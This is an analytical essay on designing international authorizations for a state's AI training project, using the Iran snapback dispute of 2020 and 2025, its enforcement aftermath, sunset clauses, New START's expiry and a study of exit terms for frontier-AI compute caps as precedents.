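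The State Department set out its case in a legal memorandum, which Pickering and Luers reprint. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States as one of the "JCPOA participants", and paragraph 11 gives any participant that is a state the right to complain. The drafters had evidently thought about limits, because they added the word "state" to exclude the European Union, but they did not exclude states that were no longer "currently" participating. The department also argued that only the Council can change the meaning of a term in its own resolution. It cited a 2020 resolution that defined "the Malian parties" by listing the government of Mali and certain armed groups, and argued that no single country could strike a name off that list by declaring that circumstances had changed. Finally, it argued that the nuclear deal was a political arrangement and not a binding treaty, so the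 United States broke no law and gave up no right under the resolution by leaving the deal.

Richard Goldberg, a former National Security Council official, defended this position in FDD's *Debunking the Legal Argument Against a U.S. Snapback* (2020). He asks why the drafters defined "participant" at all if the word's ordinary meaning was enough.

More than twenty international lawyers took the opposite view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on The United States' Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020). They argued that the United States became a participant by joining the deal, that the resolution only attached rights to that status, and that President Trump gave up both when he announced that he was ending American participation. They cite the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which held that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims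 from the same relationship.

Pickering and Luers add that the United States had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. They also invoke *estoppel*, a rule that stops a state from contradicting its own earlier statements after others have relied on them. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, had said in May 2018 that the United States was not using the resolution because "we're out of the deal". They argue too that the United States, by restoring its own sanctions, had provoked the Iranian breaches it was complaining about.

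The American argument deserves more credit than it got at the time. Lawyers do use lists like the one in paragraph 10 to fix the meaning of a term, and Foreign Policy (2020) noted that the resolution had no rule for a participant that left. The complaint that the United States skipped the procedure is also weaker than it looks, because paragraph 10 only "encourages" states to use it. But the American reading would let a government abandon all its commitments and still keep the power to end the deal for everyone else. Weller makes the decisive point that snapback exists to enforce the arrangement, while the United States was trying to destroy it from outside.

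No court ruled on the question. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members wrote to its president to reject the American claim. Indonesia, which held the presidency in August, said there was no consensus and took no action, and Niger did the same in September. On 19 September, Pompeo announced that the sanctions were back. Israel supported him, but almost every other government ignored the announcement, and the arms embargo ended on schedule on 18 October.

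Goldberg objected to the procedure as well as the result. He thought the president should have presumed the complaint valid unless another state moved to reject it. The United States would then have insisted that the motion was substantive and therefore subject to an American veto. He argued that letting the president set a complaint aside for lack of consensus gives a country without a veto a way around a permanent member's veto. His alternative has a serious flaw, because a permanent member with no right to complain could restore the sanctions by sending a letter and vetoing every challenge to it.

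The Council's inaction restored the sanctions only if the American notification was valid. The resolution gave nobody the job of deciding whether it was, so other governments settled the matter by how they behaved.

Weller also notes that, ironically, the United States could easily have ended the deal by staying in and using snapback as a participant. Denying standing to states that leave is fair, but it gives a hostile government a reason to remain a member in name only.

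### The default for State A

A friendly C might protect A even after a breach as serious as a hidden datacenter, so the default should be reversed for breaches of that kind. After a valid complaint, A should lose its permission unless the other parties agree to continue it.

The hard part is then deciding what makes a complaint valid. Galbraith divides the design of a trigger termination into three choices: who may use it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes to come into effect. A stricter choice on one can make up for a looser choice on another. She thinks the low threshold in the Iran clause was worth accepting to get the deal, but recommends higher thresholds in most other cases, particularly where one state can act alone. The case for a high threshold is stronger in an AI authorization, because a successful complaint could revive the threat of sabotage or an air strike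 as well as trade penalties.

### How many complainants

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who can complain. Suppose B and C each have a 10% chance per year of wanting to end the authorization for reasons unrelated to A's conduct, such as a change of government. If A committed a grave breach, B would complain with 90% probability and C, which is friendlier to A, with 30%. A neutral panel, if there is one, would confirm 90% of true complaints and 10% of unfounded ones. These probabilities are independent, and any complaint that meets the rule ends the authorization.

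| Rule for a valid complaint | Chance of ending without cause in five years | Chance of ending after a grave breach |
|---|---|---|
| B or C alone | 65% | 93% |
| B and C together, in the same year | 5% | 27% |
| B or C, with the panel's confirmation | 10% | 84% |

If one complainant is enough, as in Resolution 2231, A would probably lose its permission even if it behaved perfectly. Requiring two complainants protects A well, but also when it cheats. The best of the three options is to require one complainant and have a panel check the complainant's facts first, though its advantage depends heavily on the panel being accurate and independent. Suitable members would be hard to find, since many of the people who could judge a large training run work for the companies or governments involved.

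The panel should answer only a factual question, such as whether an undeclared datacenter exists, and leave the states to judge how serious the breach is. Its finding should bind them, unlike the Advisory Board's non-binding opinion in the Iran deal. If A still keeps the panel out after the short period allowed for refused inspections, the panel should treat the complaint as confirmed.

The head of the inspectorate could file complaints instead of B or C. Galbraith thinks international officials are less likely than single states to act arbitrarily, and so are better suited to wide discretion. But inspectors who could end a project worth billions with one letter would come under great pressure from both sides, and might become more cautious about reporting what they find. It is probably better for inspectors to establish the facts and leave the complaint to a government that has to answer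 for it.

### Who may complain, and when

The American attempt suggests that the clause should plainly limit the right to complain to states that have pledged restraint and are still bound by the pledge. A state should lose that right on the day it announces that it is leaving. The text should also name the body that rules on standing, perhaps the same panel, and give it a few days to decide. B's pledge not to attack should stay in force until that body rules.

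That last rule would matter more for AI than it did for Iran. In 2020 most governments could ignore Pompeo's announcement, because sanctions work only if states apply them. But if B announced that its threats were back, A could not protect its datacenter from attack by arguing that B had no standing. Galbraith argues that a complainant under Resolution 2231 must believe its complaint in good faith, and that if it plainly doesn't, other states may treat the resolution as still in force, but that remedy would come too late to protect A's datacenter.

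The rule that a state cannot rely on its own breach should also apply to complainants, but only when the panel has already found the breach. If an accusation were enough, A could answer every complaint by alleging that B had sabotaged A's training run, and B would find it hard to prove that it had not caused an ordinary failure.

### Complaints in bad faith

The timetable in the Iran deal would be too slow for an AI project that kept running. The hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips from the earlier example could perform about 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 65 days, roughly 28 times the level that MIRI's draft agreement bans. The panel should start looking for any hidden site at once, and the halt at declared sites should last until the panel rules.

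A rival could abuse that halt. If B filed one baseless complaint a year and each halted work for 65 days, A would lose 18% of its working time, and if C did the same, A would lose 36%. A 15-day limit, the period the Advisory Board had in the Iran deal, would cut the loss to about 4% per complaint. The authorization could also require B to name the listed trigger it relies on and give the panel its evidence before any halt begins. If the panel found that B had invented the evidence, B could lose, for one year, the right to complain alone. Honest mistakes should carry no penalty, or states would keep well-founded suspicions to themselves.

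B, as A's rival, might file a partly justified complaint to gain leverage rather than to end the authorization. It could then offer to withdraw the complaint in exchange for something unrelated, such as a copy of A's training methods. Resolution 2231 makes this kind of bargaining possible because only the complainant can declare the issue resolved during the 30 days. A's authorization should require B to state in its complaint what would fix the breach. If A then did it, the panel could close the case without B's consent.

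## The Iran snapback of 2025 and what followed

When France, Germany and the United Kingdom used snapback against Iran, they said what would satisfy them. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Security Council of significant non-performance, which started a 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions. Their right to give this notice was due to expire in October. Davenport (2025) reports in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* that they offered to extend that deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, complied with its obligations to IAEA inspectors and addressed their concerns about its highly enriched uranium. The offer would have given Iran more time but no security, because the threat to restore the sanctions would have remained.

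Iran had already made a small concession on 26 August, when it announced that IAEA inspectors were back in the country and could visit Bushehr, its working nuclear power plant. Israel and the United States had bombed several Iranian nuclear sites in June, but not Bushehr, and the Europeans wanted inspectors at the other sites too.

Russia also wanted more time. Its draft resolution of 25 August would have extended the deadline by six months and urged everyone to resume negotiations immediately, but it did not mention inspections. Both sides could therefore accept a delay, but they disagreed about what Iran should do in return.

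Iran could not meet the condition about negotiations by itself, because the Europeans wanted it to talk to the United States. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, had suggested that Iran was not ready for direct talks. Washington wanted Iran to give up enrichment, while Iran wanted any deal to recognize its right to enrich. Each side later blamed the other. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian said American officials failed to turn up to a meeting at the UN. It also reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi suggested Iran and France had made progress on an extension but France could not get American approval, and it quotes the Europeans as saying that Iran "did not engage seriously" with their offer.

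Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but either way the condition gave the United States, which had left the nuclear deal in 2018, some influence over whether the European complaint went ahead. In an AI authorization, if B agreed to drop its complaint only once A had reached an understanding with C, C could stop B from dropping it by staying away from the talks. It would be safer to limit conditions to things A can do alone.

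### The Cairo arrangement and the two votes

On 9 September, twelve days into the countdown, Araghchi and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, signed an arrangement in Cairo to restart cooperation. They did not publish it. Grossi said it gave a "clear understanding of the procedures for inspections", but Araghchi told Iranian television that the two sides would still have to discuss what access inspectors would get, and that this would depend on reports Iran had yet to issue.

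The Europeans found the arrangement insufficient because it set no dates for visiting the bombed sites. They also wanted to know what had happened to the uranium. Their doubts were reasonable, because the arrangement's two signatories disagreed about what it allowed. But the arrangement was the only plan anyone had for getting inspectors back into those sites.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft resolution on 8 September. It delayed the vote while negotiations continued, according to Security Council Report (2025), an organization that follows the Council's work. The Council rejected the draft on 19 September, with only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voting to continue sanctions relief.

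Russia and China tried again a week later. Their draft would have delayed the sanctions until 18 April 2026 and allowed for a further extension, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). It also welcomed the Cairo arrangement and urged the parties to negotiate. The Council rejected it on 26 September by the same vote of four in favour, nine against and two abstentions.

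The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, which was 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York. This is why some accounts date their return to 27 September and others to 28 September. FDD (2025), the Washington think tank that had defended the American attempt in 2020, lists the main measures:

- a freeze on Iranian assets abroad
- embargoes on arms and missile technology
- a ban on testing ballistic missiles
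- a ban on enriching uranium and reprocessing plutonium
- a ban on nuclear trade with Iran

### Whether the complaint was valid

The European case for snapback relied mainly on Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% before the June strikes. The nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67%, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90%. The Europeans also complained that nobody was monitoring some of the most sensitive sites. Iran could blame the strikes for at least part of that, but not for the uranium, which it had accumulated before them.

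Russia's mission to the UN set out its position before the Europeans complained. In its note, *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, Polyanskiy (2025) argues that Iran's breaches were a lawful response to the American withdrawal. Iran had continued to comply for a year after President Trump left the deal, and the deal lets a participant treat an unresolved issue as grounds to stop performing. This is a good reason to sympathize with Iran, but it doesn't show that the complaint was invalid. Resolution 2231 requires only that the complainant believe there is significant non-performance, and it makes no exception for a state with a good excuse.

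The note also accuses the Europeans of defaulting on the deal themselves. The deal required them to lift certain sanctions on 18 October 2023, but they kept them in place. According to Polyanskiy, they also went along with American sanctions that the deal was supposed to end. Iran, Russia and China later quoted the opinion on Namibia that international lawyers had used against the United States in 2020.

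The missed date is probably Russia's best argument, because the Europeans missed it deliberately. However, Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, and the Europeans had never left the deal as the United States had. In *UN Sanctions on Iran*, Sedehi, a doctoral student in international law at Oxford, is also cautious about the argument that a complainant must have "clean hands". The International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to dismiss claims at the start on that ground, although it has not ruled out considering the argument later in a case. Sedehi thinks Iran and its supporters would do better to appeal to reciprocity and good faith.

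Russia's procedural objection is that the Europeans went to the Council without finishing the deal's own dispute procedure. They had begun it by letter in January 2020, but Sedehi writes that the Joint Commission never convened and nobody took the later steps. Polyanskiy adds that the Joint Commission never decided to start the procedure and that the participants reached no consensus on it. The Europeans had themselves made the same objection when Iran justified its own breaches.

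That last argument would have made snapback useless, because if a complaint needed consensus in the Joint Commission, Iran could have blocked any complaint against itself. The resolution also only encourages participants to use the procedure. But Polyanskiy is right that the text doesn't explain how a complainant starts the procedure, when the countdown begins, or whether weekends count. A and B could settle these points quickly before signing, and would find it much harder to agree on them during a crisis.

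The Europeans have the stronger case on the text. No court has ruled on it, so other governments have again had to decide the question by how they act. This time most of the Council's members accept that the sanctions are back, and their return is announced on the website of the Council's sanctions committee. Russia asked the UN to remove the announcement, arguing that UN officials should not take sides.

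Russia and China maintain that snapback never happened. They and Iran hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the old sanctions ended permanently. Russia and China are less isolated on this question than the United States was in 2020, when thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected its snapback claim. The measures that enforce the sanctions need Russian and Chinese cooperation.

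### A committee without a chair

The restored resolutions include Resolution 1737 of 2006, which set up a committee to run the sanctions. The committee decides which people and companies to list, considers exemptions and looks into violations. All fifteen Council members sit on it, and it works by consensus, even when setting a meeting's agenda. When the chair proposes a decision, any member can stop it by objecting within ten days. Russia or China can therefore prevent the committee from doing anything.

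Russia and China have blocked the appointment of a chair for the Security Council's Iran sanctions committee. In March 2026, the United States asked other Council members to press the two countries to allow the appointment (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*). Pakistan's delegate complained that the dispute was also delaying the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees. The Council met again in June for a briefing on the committee's work, but a preview of that meeting, Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), listed nobody to give the briefing. In September, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reported that Russia and China were still blocking the committee's work.

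The old resolutions also provide for a panel of experts to investigate violations. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members, but the Council never approved them, so the panel did no work in the year after snapback. Unlike the committee, the panel has a fixed term. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend it for another year. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the extension.

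The Council had split the same way over whether to discuss the matter at all. The United Nations records the same vote count for the June meeting, and Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* and News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) report it for meetings in September and October.

| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
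|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Rejected |
| 26 September 2025 | Delay the sanctions by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Rejected |
| March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 10 September 2026 | Discuss Iran's nuclear programme | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
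| 17 September 2026 | Extend the expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 27 October 2026 | Discuss Iran's nuclear programme | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |

Eleven votes were enough to hold a meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions, but they were not enough to preserve the panel. Resolution 2231 reversed the default only for the return of the sanctions. Once the sanctions were back, any step that needed a new decision was subject to the ordinary rules, so Russia and China could still veto the means of enforcing them, even though they had been unable to veto the sanctions themselves. Some analysts had expected this, including Security Council Report, which noted before the sanctions returned that Russia and China might contest the committee and the panel.

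The drafters could have avoided part of the problem by giving the panel the same protection as the sanctions, so that it kept working unless the Council voted to end it. An AI authorization could go further and name, at signing, the people who would monitor any restored penalties, because by the time B files a complaint, A's allies will have a reason to object to every candidate.

### Trade and national enforcement

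UN sanctions are binding even without a working committee. Governments apply them through their own laws, and those that accept the European position have a legal basis for doing so. The European Union restored its own economic sanctions on 29 September 2025, including a ban on buying Iranian oil. This is probably the clearest practical effect of snapback, but its economic impact is hard to measure because the threat of American sanctions had already driven many European companies out of Iran after 2018.

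American enforcement is weaker evidence of the clause's effect. On the day of the veto, the United States announced measures against two companies that it accused of helping sanctioned Iranians move money through digital currencies. AP describes a wider American campaign to cut Iran off from its remaining economic partners. The United States restored its own sanctions in 2018 without using snapback, so it could have taken these steps without it too. A fall in Iran's trade since September 2025 would not be clear evidence either, because Iran has also been at war for part of that time.

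The arms embargo seems to have had little effect on Russia. An editorial from VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports an accusation that Russia has repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The accusation comes from one of Russia's main opponents in the dispute, and the panel of experts would have been responsible for investigating it. Such trade would be consistent with Russia's position that the embargo does not exist.

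Behnam Ben Taleblu is an Iran specialist at FDD, an organization that strongly supported snapback. Before the sanctions returned, he told RFE/RL (2025) that snapback would have no impact unless governments enforced it, and that he would judge its success by whether the Americans and Europeans managed to recreate the panel of experts. By that test, it has failed so far. Sedehi gives Iran's legal arguments more weight but reaches a similar practical conclusion. He expects violations to go unaddressed, and many states may not apply the sanctions at all while the Council is divided over whether they exist.

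The French ambassador to the UN still calls the sanctions "a crucial instrument to encourage Iran" to return to its obligations. One alternative to the panel would be a monitoring team outside the UN that includes France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A group of governments set up a similar team for North Korea after Russia ended the UN panel on that country in 2024. Russia could not veto such a team, but all four countries have accused Iran, so their findings would carry less weight with undecided governments.

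### Inspections before and after snapback

Inspectors lost access to Iran's main nuclear sites three months before the sanctions returned. Israel began striking Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the strikes. The IAEA withdrew all inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, and Iran stopped cooperating with the agency. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

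The strikes also explain why the ban on enrichment changed little at first. The restored resolutions prohibit Iran from enriching uranium, but Davenport noted in September 2025 that Iran did not appear to be enriching any, because the strikes had damaged its plants. The halt therefore cannot be attributed to snapback.

Snapback did directly set back inspections. Araghchi had suggested on the day of the European notice that it could reverse Iran's progress with the IAEA, and once the sanctions were back, Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement. How much access this lost is hard to tell. Inspectors had visited Bushehr and a research reactor in Tehran, neither of which had been bombed, and Iran continued to let them into some undamaged sites occasionally. Snapback therefore ended a plan for inspections that might have worked but had not yet got inspectors into any bombed site.

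The threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions did. Iran let inspectors back into Bushehr after weeks of European warnings, and signed the Cairo arrangement after the countdown had begun. This fits Galbraith's expectation that a complainant may gain more from threatening to end an agreement than from ending it. After 27 September the Europeans could no longer offer to hold the sanctions back, only to help lift them through a new resolution, a difficulty Polyanskiy had warned about.

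But the Europeans could not have kept threatening snapback indefinitely, because their right to complain was about to expire. The realistic alternative was to extend the deadline. Davenport thought an extension could give Iran and the United States time to return to negotiations, though she was unsure a short one would be enough.

### The war of 2026 and the referral

The second large loss of access came with another war. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that fighting began on 28 February 2026 and lasted 40 days, and that nuclear facilities were attacked again. In mid-September, Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reported Grossi as saying that inspectors had had virtually no access for six months. Six months earlier was March, soon after the war began and more than five months after snapback.

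There is little reason to think snapback caused this war, since Israel and the United States had already attacked Iran once, before the Europeans complained. The return of sanctions did not end diplomacy either. China's representative told the Council in March 2026 that the United States had joined Israel in military action before the latest nuclear talks had concluded, which means talks had resumed after sanctions returned. Snapback may have added to the mistrust, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other causes.

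The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection obligations in June 2026. On 9 September it voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes both decisions to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites or report on its nuclear material. Iran's ambassador replied that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible".

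In 2006 a similar referral led the Council to order Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, and then to impose sanctions when Iran refused. The Council is unlikely to do much this time. Most of its members believe that the sanctions from that period are already in force, and Russia or China could veto any new ones. Snapback let the Europeans bypass the veto, but only once, and they had used it a year before the referral.

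The uranium is still unaccounted for. Davenport wrote in 2025 that Iran had probably moved it to tunnels at Isfahan before American strikes hit the entrance. Grossi told the Council in October 2026 that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. Remote monitoring had found no sign of repairs at the damaged sites, but he said nothing could replace a visit. Iran's envoy to the UN had stressed the previous month that the IAEA had reported no diversion. Both statements can be true because the agency has not been able to inspect. State A could likewise say that inspectors had reported no violation at a datacenter they had never entered.

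Iran now links the return of inspectors to military threats more than to sanctions. *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* (JNS, from an AP story) reports that in November Iran told the IAEA inspections could not resume until "the root causes of the present situation" had been dealt with, and complained of American threats to attack its nuclear facilities again. The United States and the three European governments answered that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports their statement that the agency has been unable to keep track of the enriched uranium for a year and a half, a period that begins with the June 2025 strikes.

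Grossi has proposed gradual technical steps and a return to the Cairo arrangement, which he says would address Iran's security concerns while allowing verification. Iran has shown little interest. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Pezeshkian had earlier offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, so Iran's position may be negotiable. But lifting the UN sanctions alone would not meet its stated demand.

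### Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In August 2025 Iran threatened that if the UN sanctions returned, it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it promises not to build nuclear weapons and must accept inspections. One member of parliament said that parliament needed only 24 hours to approve the necessary steps. On 26 September, with the sanctions about to return, President Pezeshkian said that Iran would stay in the treaty, so Iran did not carry out the most serious retaliation it had threatened.

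The idea returned more than a year later, on 12 November 2026, when the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the government to consider leaving the treaty. Three days later, Iranian state outlet Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that a senior member of parliament had questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. The chairman of parliament's national security commission then said that members had already drafted the bills and could pass them quickly once the state decided, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

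The case for leaving now rests on the attacks and the threat of more, so the push to withdraw is not a delayed effect of snapback. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы* reports that Iran's foreign ministry confirms officials are discussing withdrawal but says the country formally remains a party. Russia, which has defended Iran throughout the sanctions dispute, does not want it to leave. To withdraw, Iran would have to send the Security Council a letter explaining the extraordinary events behind its decision, and the withdrawal would take effect three months later.

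## Sunset clauses and renewal

France, Germany and the United Kingdom timed their complaint against Iran partly around a deadline. Iran had been exceeding the nuclear deal's limits for six years, but the power to restore UN sanctions was due to end on 18 October 2025 whether or not Iran was complying. An AI authorization would also have end dates, and their effect would depend heavily on whether they ended the permission, the restrictions on the project, or the power to reimpose penalties.

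### What expires and who gains

If State A's permission expires, State B gains, because its threats apply again without B having to prove a breach or win a vote, and A has to ask B for any extension. If the restrictions expire while the permission continues, A gains, because it can train a model of any size and B still may not interfere. If the power to reimpose penalties expires, new penalties have to pass under the ordinary voting rules, which favours whichever state can block them. In the invented example, that might be C, A's friend. In Iran's case, it was Russia and China, which would have regained the vetoes that snapback bypassed.

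The Iran deal staggered its end dates. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* lists how long each measure lasts. The limits on Iran's nuclear work run from January 2016, when the deal took practical effect, and the UN measures run from October 2015.

| Measure | Length | End date in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| UN arms embargo | 5 years | October 2020 |
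| UN missile restrictions | 8 years | October 2023 |
| Power to restore UN sanctions | 10 years | October 2025 |
| Limit on operating centrifuges | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Caps on enrichment level and uranium stockpile | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | 25 years | January 2041 |

The cap on enrichment would therefore have lasted more than five years longer than the power to enforce it. If Iran had exceeded the cap in 2028, a participant could still have complained to the Joint Commission, but new UN sanctions would have needed Russian and Chinese consent. The negotiators seem to have noticed this. Security Council Report recorded in 2015 that, on the day they concluded the deal, the five permanent members, Germany and the EU's foreign policy chief wrote to the Secretary-General that they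 would seek a new resolution after ten years to extend snapback for another five. The extension would have closed most of the gap, but the letter only stated an intention. Russia and China, which had joined in the letter, proposed a six-month extension when the ten years were nearly up.

Iran's sanctions relief had no end date, and it would have become permanent if 18 October 2025 had passed without a snapback. Paragraph 8 of the UN Security Council resolution would then have ruled out any further use of the old sanctions resolutions and taken Iran's nuclear programme off the Council's agenda. Davenport told Just Security that leaving the agenda mattered to Iran because it wanted other states to see it as a normal member of the NPT.

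A's five-year authorization has the opposite default, since the threats return when it expires. I think most governments in B's position would insist on this. Iran was supposed to end up with the same rights as other countries, whereas A gets an exception to a rule that still binds everyone else, and B would hardly agree to make that exception permanent just because time had passed.

The power to reimpose penalties should last as long as A's permission, and inspections of the trained models should outlast both. The Iran nuclear deal is a precedent for the longer inspections, since it provided for 25 years of monitoring at uranium mines, ten years longer than its cap on enrichment.

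### The deadline of 18 October 2025

Snapback takes 30 days and the power to use it expired on 18 October, so the last day the Europeans could start it was 17 September. A complaint that day would have brought the sanctions back just as 18 October began. A complaint on 18 September would have been a day late, because paragraph 9 of the resolution cancels the expiry only if the old sanctions already apply again, not if a complaint is still pending.

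The Europeans filed their complaint on 28 August, seven weeks before the power would have expired. Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency for October and could have used its control of procedure to obstruct them (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). By complaining before the end of August, they could finish the 30 days before Russia took the chair (The Soufan Center, 2025).

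Davenport thought that if Europe had let the date pass, the Council would have been unlikely to put new pressure on Iran unless Iran clearly moved to build a weapon. A commentary in PubAffairs Bruxelles (2025) argued for postponing the date, because Europe would lose its leverage over Iran whether it used the power or let it expire.

Both sides proposed to extend the deadline by six months. The Europeans made their offer in a letter of 8 August and attached conditions. Russia and China proposed an extension to 18 April 2026 without conditions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) reports that several Council members voted no because the proposal had no conditions. Slovenia wanted precisely defined conditions, and Sierra Leone wanted concrete, dated steps to restore inspectors' access and lower enrichment levels.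 Pakistan, which voted yes, said that more time was a precondition for any progress.

The draft also left unclear whether it would affect the European complaint, which had only a day or so left to run. The text that the Jewish Virtual Library reprints moves the end of the ten-year term but does not mention the complaint. Most delegates treated the draft as a way to hold back the sanctions, but a lawyer could have argued that it left the complaint alone and only gave the Europeans six more months to file another. Any renewal clause in an AI authorization should state what happens to a complaint that is already under way.

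If A, B and C did let the power to reimpose penalties expire before the permission, they could remove much of the rush by letting B keep that power over any complaint it filed before the expiry date, however long the panel took. They could also let B extend the power once, by six months, without anyone else's consent. A would face six more months under a rule it had already accepted, and B would no longer have to choose between complaining too early and never complaining. B should get only one extension, because otherwise it could keep postponing the end date.

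Governments can dispute even a fixed expiry date. Iran claims that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule, as printed in Iran Watch's *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025). The United Nations' *Non-proliferation* records the British claim that the resolution remains in force. Which claim is right depends on whether snapback had cancelled the expiry. If an AI authorization allows an event to cancel its end date, it also needs a body that can rule on whether that event took place.

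### New START runs out of extensions

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed a single extension of up to five years. The two governments used that extension in 2021 (Breaking Defense, 2026). When the extension ended on 5 February 2026, they could keep the limits only by negotiating a new treaty or making informal promises.

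President Vladimir Putin had proposed such a promise on 22 September 2025. Both sides would observe New START's main limits for one more year, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. The United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. In Abu Dhabi, officials also discussed a six-month understanding, which Russia confirmed and the United States did not. Hours after the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a better one, DW (2026) reports.

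Some American objections concerned Russia's conduct. Trump said Russia was grossly violating the treaty, and Russia had suspended its participation in February 2023, while promising to respect the caps. Other objections concerned weapons the treaty had never covered. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that it left out Russia's tactical nuclear weapons, and he also wanted to deal with China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks. The United States could have raised these points in any year since 2010, but when the treaty came up for expiry, it could let the limits end by doing nothing.

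The lapse did not set off an immediate build-up. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did. This is mildly encouraging, but the end of an AI permission would probably go less smoothly. Each government regained the right to deploy more warheads after New START ended, but could wait to see what the other did. When A's permission ends, B regains the right to sabotage A's datacenter, and A can't tell from B's silence whether B will do so.

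### Finke's study of exit terms

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper (Finke 2026), is the most detailed study of how an AI agreement should end. It deals with a cap on training compute that applies to every signatory, so a restriction expires rather than a permission. Finke calls any event that raises the cap a *relaxation condition*. The paper assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, that some weaker states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's computers. Under these assumptions, signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

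Finke looked at arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None defines what success would bring it to an end. They mostly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave before the goal is met. The required notice ranges from three months under New START and the Biological Weapons Convention to two years under the Washington treaty. Notice from one party ended the Washington treaty for all of them.

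The paper then rates possible relaxation conditions on four criteria. *Accuracy* is whether the condition tracks the danger, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper or somebody tries to stop it from being met. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that it has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether a state that changes its mind has a way out. *Precedent* is whether earlier treaties have used something similar with success. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

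| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
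| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit does well on every criterion except the one Finke considers most important. Developers who expect the cap to end can spend the term preparing to race, and interested parties know when to lobby. Only preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, rates highly for accuracy. Finke discusses several ways to measure preparedness, including a council of experts and tests in which paid attackers try to make a model produce harmful output, but recommends none.

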